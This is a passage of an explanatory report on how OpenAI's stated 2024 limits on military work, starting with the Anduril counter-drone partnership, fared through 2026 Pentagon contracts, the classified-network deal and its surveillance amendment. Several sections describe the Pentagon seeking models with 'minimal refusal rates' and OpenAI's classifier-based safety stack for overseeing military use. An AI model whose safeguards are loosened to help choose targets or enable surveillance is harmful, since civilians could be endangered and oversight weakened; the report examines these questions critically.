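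Forlini's article also suggests that OpenAI started some relevant testing late. Sarah Yager, who became the company's first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June 2026, said she had brought in international experts to write prompts about high-stakes situations. Engineers adjusted the models in response. She said this "had never been done before." If she meant at OpenAI, the company had been pursuing military work for at least a year and a half without such a test.

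Supporters of military AI can reply that the existing methods are slow and error-prone too. MIT Technology Review wrote that one soldier may turn a camera by hand to look for a drone and then send its location to a second soldier through a basic messaging app. Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher who supported the OpenAI partnership, told the magazine that more data and better processing could improve accuracy and precision as well as speed. She also said that nobody was building an AI system to run the whole chain of decisions, and that American policy would prevent it.

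The war in Iran has since given the military much more experience with AI, though that experience is better evidence that AI is fast than that it is accurate. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Hendrix and colleagues that American forces could not have struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours without AI. He also warned that AI targeting systems in Ukraine and Gaza were prone to mistakes, amid growing reports of harm to civilians.

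A useful test for counter-drone work would compare how many drones operators miss, and how many friendly aircraft they wrongly flag, with and without the model. Either mistake could kill someone. OpenAI and Anduril gave no such figures when they announced the deal. Khlaaf's argument is a strong reason to demand them, but it does not prove that the model would do worse than the methods it was meant to improve.

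### Enforcing a vague rule

Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept in January 2024 that the wording of OpenAI's new policy was vague and raised questions about enforcement. She found the timing notable, given the use of AI systems in targeting civilians in Gaza. A broad principle such as "Don't harm others" may help an ordinary ChatGPT user, but a military contractor can't easily tell from it whether an interceptor is permitted.

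Clear wording would not have been enough, however, because a company also needs contracts that give it the right to object and some way to learn how customers are using its models. The old ban was plain, yet the Pentagon reportedly tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft while it was in force, as Gizmodo recounted. OpenAI and Anduril may have agreed on much more exact limits than those in the public policies, but they kept the text of their agreement private, so employees and outsiders had only the companies' descriptions of it.

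The Pentagon has since tried to reduce suppliers' control. Before ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, in February 2026, the department asked for a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of a model. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, this meant that OpenAI could not impose its own restrictions for moral or technical reasons. Under such a term, the precise wording of OpenAI's policies makes little difference. Khlaaf had warned two years earlier that the company was replacing a standard of safety with one of legality.

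OpenAI also trains its models to decline some requests, which offers another means of enforcement. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for airstrikes. The Pentagon sought special models with "minimal refusal rates," according to a contract document that the site obtained through a public-records lawsuit. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) includes OpenAI's response that the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract did not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final version but later retracted this.

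The document is therefore evidence only of what the Pentagon wanted. Outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI accepted, because the government blacked out the corresponding section of the later agreement. Some loosening of a model's restrictions would also be sensible, since a model that refused to discuss an approaching weapon would be useless to someone defending a base.

Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. But she also objected to private companies setting any limits on warfare, which she regards as the obligation of states. That objection is hard to reconcile with a demand that OpenAI police its military customers more strictly. OpenAI would help decide how a country fights if it enforced its own rules, but deferring to the law would mean permitting whatever the law has not yet addressed. Emile Ayoub and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice,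 who also contributed to the collection by Hendrix and colleagues, want Congress to close that gap in the law with binding safeguards on autonomous weapons.

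## How far the limits OpenAI stated in 2024 have held

Two years after OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership, there is no public evidence that OpenAI's models are working in a counter-drone system in the field or that the companies have demonstrated a joint product. OpenAI's other military work, which grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, is therefore the better test of the limits it stated in 2024.

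### What became of the Anduril partnership

Anduril's own counter-drone business did well in those years. In October 2025, after a competition, the Army chose the company to supply fire control for its counter-drone defenses, according to *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025). Fire control is the equipment and software that work out how to aim at a target and hit it. It comes after the step the companies had described for OpenAI's models, which was helping people interpret alerts.

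In March 2026 an Army-run task force picked Anduril's Lattice as the core command-and-control system for counter-drone work. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the first order was worth $87 million, under a deal that could reach $20 billion over ten years. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said that no money was attached to the larger figure and that the deal was only a means of placing future orders.

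Neither award shows that OpenAI contributed anything. Ames mentions neither OpenAI nor Lattice, and Anduril had a working counter-drone system before the partnership began.

The war in Iran began on 28 February 2026. In March, MIT Technology Review discussed where OpenAI's technology might be used in the conflict, but the reports of actual use concern a competitor, Anthropic. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models for work that included identifying targets. The independent journalist Poulson wrote in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Anthropic provided the language model used with Maven, the military's targeting system.

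In 2024, OpenAI employees feared that the company's technology would spread from Anduril's counter-drone software into Anduril's other weapons. Nobody has shown that this happened, but people outside the companies can't rule it out. The partnership may have produced very little.

### Defensive work only

Executives told employees in 2024 that the Anduril work was solely defensive. That assurance covered only the Anduril deal, so OpenAI did not contradict it by taking on other kinds of military work within seven months.

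In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains." Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* calls it the company's first formal Pentagon contract. The examples made public at the time were mostly administrative or protective, such as improving health care for service members, simplifying purchasing and strengthening cyber defense.

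The contract papers describe broader aims. The Intercept sued for public records and obtained more than 400 pages on OpenAI's contract and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI. The four companies agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The Pentagon hoped that repeated testing would refine the companies' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

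Pentagon officials could also brief the companies on military missions and threats, and the companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join crisis simulations and forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this last task gave companies a conflict of interest, and that independent assessments would serve the public better.

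Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher, went further, saying the papers showed engineers working closely with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing." The published passages support her claim of close collaboration better than her list of uses. They show that OpenAI accepted a contract whose scope included combat, but the government blacked out the descriptions of tools added later, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI built anything for targeting.

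OpenAI may also have done less work under the contract than the headline figure would pay for. Poulson found that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to it by spring 2026. OpenAI had received more, $3.5 million, for training US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, to use AI platforms.

OpenAI moved more clearly beyond defensive uses in February 2026, through a Pentagon competition to develop software for controlling swarms of drones by voice. It had partnered with two of the companies selected to compete, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Two unnamed people said OpenAI's technology would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect weapons to it or have authority over targets.

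If those accounts are right, OpenAI kept its models out of the decision to attack. But a drone swarm isn't defensive in the way a base's drone detector is. The drones would act on the instructions, so a translation error could matter as much as a mistaken summary of an alert.

OpenAI stopped using the distinction between offensive and defensive work as a general rule in July 2026. In its principles for national security work, it argued that the same capability or operation can count as either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. It said it would instead ask whether people kept meaningful judgment over the use of force.

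This argument has some merit. Software that finds a drone's launch site, for example, can help soldiers take cover or bomb the site. The new test is also stricter in one respect, because OpenAI said it would consider whether a human reviewer could understand and stop a system or was only nominally in charge.

It is looser in another respect. OpenAI wrote that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action." People must decide what type of target a system may engage, for how long, in what area and under what constraints. Within those bounds, a weapon could apparently choose and strike individual targets without someone approving each one. The executives who defended the Anduril deal in 2024 had not described anything like this.

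Much of OpenAI's newest security work is still defensive. In the month before it published the principles, it set up partnerships to share its cyber defense tools with eight countries, including Japan, France and Poland, and with European Union institutions. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO received this access in November 2026. During an exercise that month, OpenAI helped NATO operators build and deploy AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

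### Unclassified work only

OpenAI never promised to stay off classified networks. It later wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had held back because it did not think its safeguards and systems were ready. On 27 February 2026, at the end of a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on those networks.

Anthropic's models were already in use on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out.

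Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that Altman told employees at a meeting that afternoon that a deal was emerging, and announced it a few hours later. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label for suppliers treated as a security danger. A federal judge overturned the designation in August.

OpenAI said it opposed the designation, wanted to calm the dispute, and had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It still gained from the timing, since it signed on the day the government expelled OpenAI's main rival on classified networks.

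Altman called the deal "definitely rushed," which seems inconsistent with the explanation that OpenAI had waited until its safeguards were ready. Both could be true, since the company may have spent months preparing the technology and only hours settling the terms, but it had to amend those terms within three days.

The Pentagon can now also bring OpenAI's staff much closer to military operations. Under a contract document dated 27 February, the company will send engineers to help government employees install and use its system. These engineers may work in "warfighting support settings," including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare.

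### Who sets the rules

When OpenAI won its June 2025 contract, it said every use had to be consistent with its usage policies, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Signs $200M Defense Department Deal, Then Calms Fears About Weaponized AI* reported. Eight months later, it gave up that condition by accepting the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

OpenAI announced that deal on 9 February 2026, but service members had to wait more than six months to use ChatGPT on the platform. In June the company expected to launch it in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The service opened on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). It covers only unclassified work.

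OpenAI kept some control through the product. Semafor reported that OpenAI was supplying the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse some requests. Google and xAI had accepted the same clause and removed some of their models' restrictions.

The February agreement for classified networks also allows "all lawful purposes." OpenAI said it had secured three "red lines" that bar the Pentagon from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as scoring citizens' behavior.

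The contract language that OpenAI published is narrower than this summary. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The clause on high-stakes decisions similarly depends on whether existing rules require a person's approval.

This may help explain why the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sounded very similar to those it had rejected from Anthropic. Anthropic wanted explicit bans, while OpenAI tied its limits largely to existing law and policy. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* cautions that the two contracts can't be compared thoroughly because neither is fully public.

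OpenAI replied that the Pentagon could not avoid the limits by changing the rules, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood when it was signed. The published text only partly supports this. It dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023 but elsewhere refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without dates.

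#### The surveillance gap and the March amendment

Fortune (2026) reported that legal and policy experts quickly saw a potential gap in the language on surveillance, since a ban based on the law may not cover surveillance that the law allows. American agencies can often buy records of people's locations, finances and internet searches from data brokers without a warrant. An AI system could combine these scattered records into a detailed profile of almost anyone.

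According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown agreed that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered," particularly about new ways AI could enable lawful surveillance.

On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that forbids deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Poulson noted that OpenAI had an active contract with Cyber Command at the time. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict the Pentagon's statement, but Cyber Command and the NSA have shared a leader.

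The amendment directly addressed the experts' main example, but it still covers only intentional surveillance of Americans. Staff heard at the February meeting that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for OpenAI's leaders, though the leaders seemed to accept that governments would spy on their adversaries.

#### Whether the safeguards can work

OpenAI's main defense is that it does not rely on contract language alone. It runs its own "safety stack," including smaller models called classifiers that check how people use the main model and can block some actions. It provides the models only through the cloud, not on edge devices such as drones. Employees with security clearances help run the system, and the company can end the contract if the government violates its terms.

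OpenAI argued that the cloud-only design rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would have to carry the model on board. The design is a barrier to using the model in a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its signals. It matters less for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could receive instructions from a model in a data center. It also doesn't stop officers from using a model to help choose targets that people then attack.

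OpenAI also said in February that its design would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines. By July it was more cautious, writing in its principles that its visibility into highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited." The contract's section on system oversight might specify how much OpenAI can see, but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no equivalent section in the papers it received for Google's and xAI's agreements, so OpenAI may well have negotiated more than its competitors did.

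The Intercept revealed in September 2026 that the Pentagon had requested "minimal refusal rates," which is also relevant to the safety stack. OpenAI says it rejected that wording.

The documents give some reason to doubt that account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. On 6 February, OpenAI and the government had also signed a separate document stating that they agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number. But their signatures do not show which text they had agreed to, and parties often keep the same version number through several drafts.

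Altman told employees on 27 February that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply, which fits the company's denial.

Altman has also said that OpenAI does not make the military's operational decisions. The company's 2026 principles likewise leave decisions about force to governments that are accountable to their publics and follow the law. OpenAI thus kept considerable control over what technology it supplies and where that technology runs, but gave up most of its say over what the military uses it for. A customer bound by the 2024 usage policies would have had to satisfy OpenAI on both the technology and its use.

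### The influence of staff and former officials

Employees had more effect on the company in 2026 than they are known to have had in 2024. Semafor reported that OpenAI's leaders spent months considering whether staff would accept the GenAI.mil contract before agreeing to it. Some employees favored it, partly because they did not want xAI's model, Grok, to have an advantage with the military.

They had much less time to consider the classified agreement, which Altman announced within hours of telling them about it. The open letter from Google and OpenAI employees added to the pressure on the company in early 2026, most of which came in the days around the agreement. The March amendment addressed one of the central complaints.

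That is reasonable evidence that objections worked, but staff were not the only people objecting. Lawyers and policy experts had criticized the same clause in public. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the agreement later in March, after the company had changed the wording.

Staff had a more formal role in developing the July principles. OpenAI held listening sessions across the company, consulted employees from its research, safety, policy and government teams, and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give independent advice. OpenAI says the principles apply to its existing Pentagon work. But the company also rejected a firm line between offense and defense in the same document, so the larger role for employees did not restore the assurance their colleagues received in 2024.

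Former officials have gained more influence. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier after reported clashes with Hegseth. As Army secretary he had promoted cheap battlefield drones and fewer restrictions on the contractors that develop them. OpenAI says he will advise governments and companies on using AI for national security and help its teams understand what security institutions need.

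Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, called OpenAI's appointment of a former Army Secretary part of a trend in which the company hires prominent officials to strengthen its government business. He also thought it could raise concerns about conflicts of interest (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). The hiring shows that OpenAI expects to do more defense work, but not which projects it will refuse. A former Army Secretary may be better placed than most people to recognize a bad project.

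### The limits and their outcomes

| Limit in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models go only into Anduril's counter-drone software | No public evidence of a breach, or of any use in the field |
| The work is solely defensive | Not known to be broken for the Anduril deal; OpenAI has since accepted contracts that cover combat and rejected the distinction as a general rule |
| The purpose is to protect US and allied personnel | Still the stated purpose of the Anduril deal; the Pentagon contracts cover many other purposes |
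| The work complies with OpenAI's usage policies | Replaced in the 2026 Pentagon deals by "all lawful uses"; the classified agreement adds three prohibitions |
| The work is unclassified (in practice, never a promise) | Ended by the agreement of 27 February 2026 |
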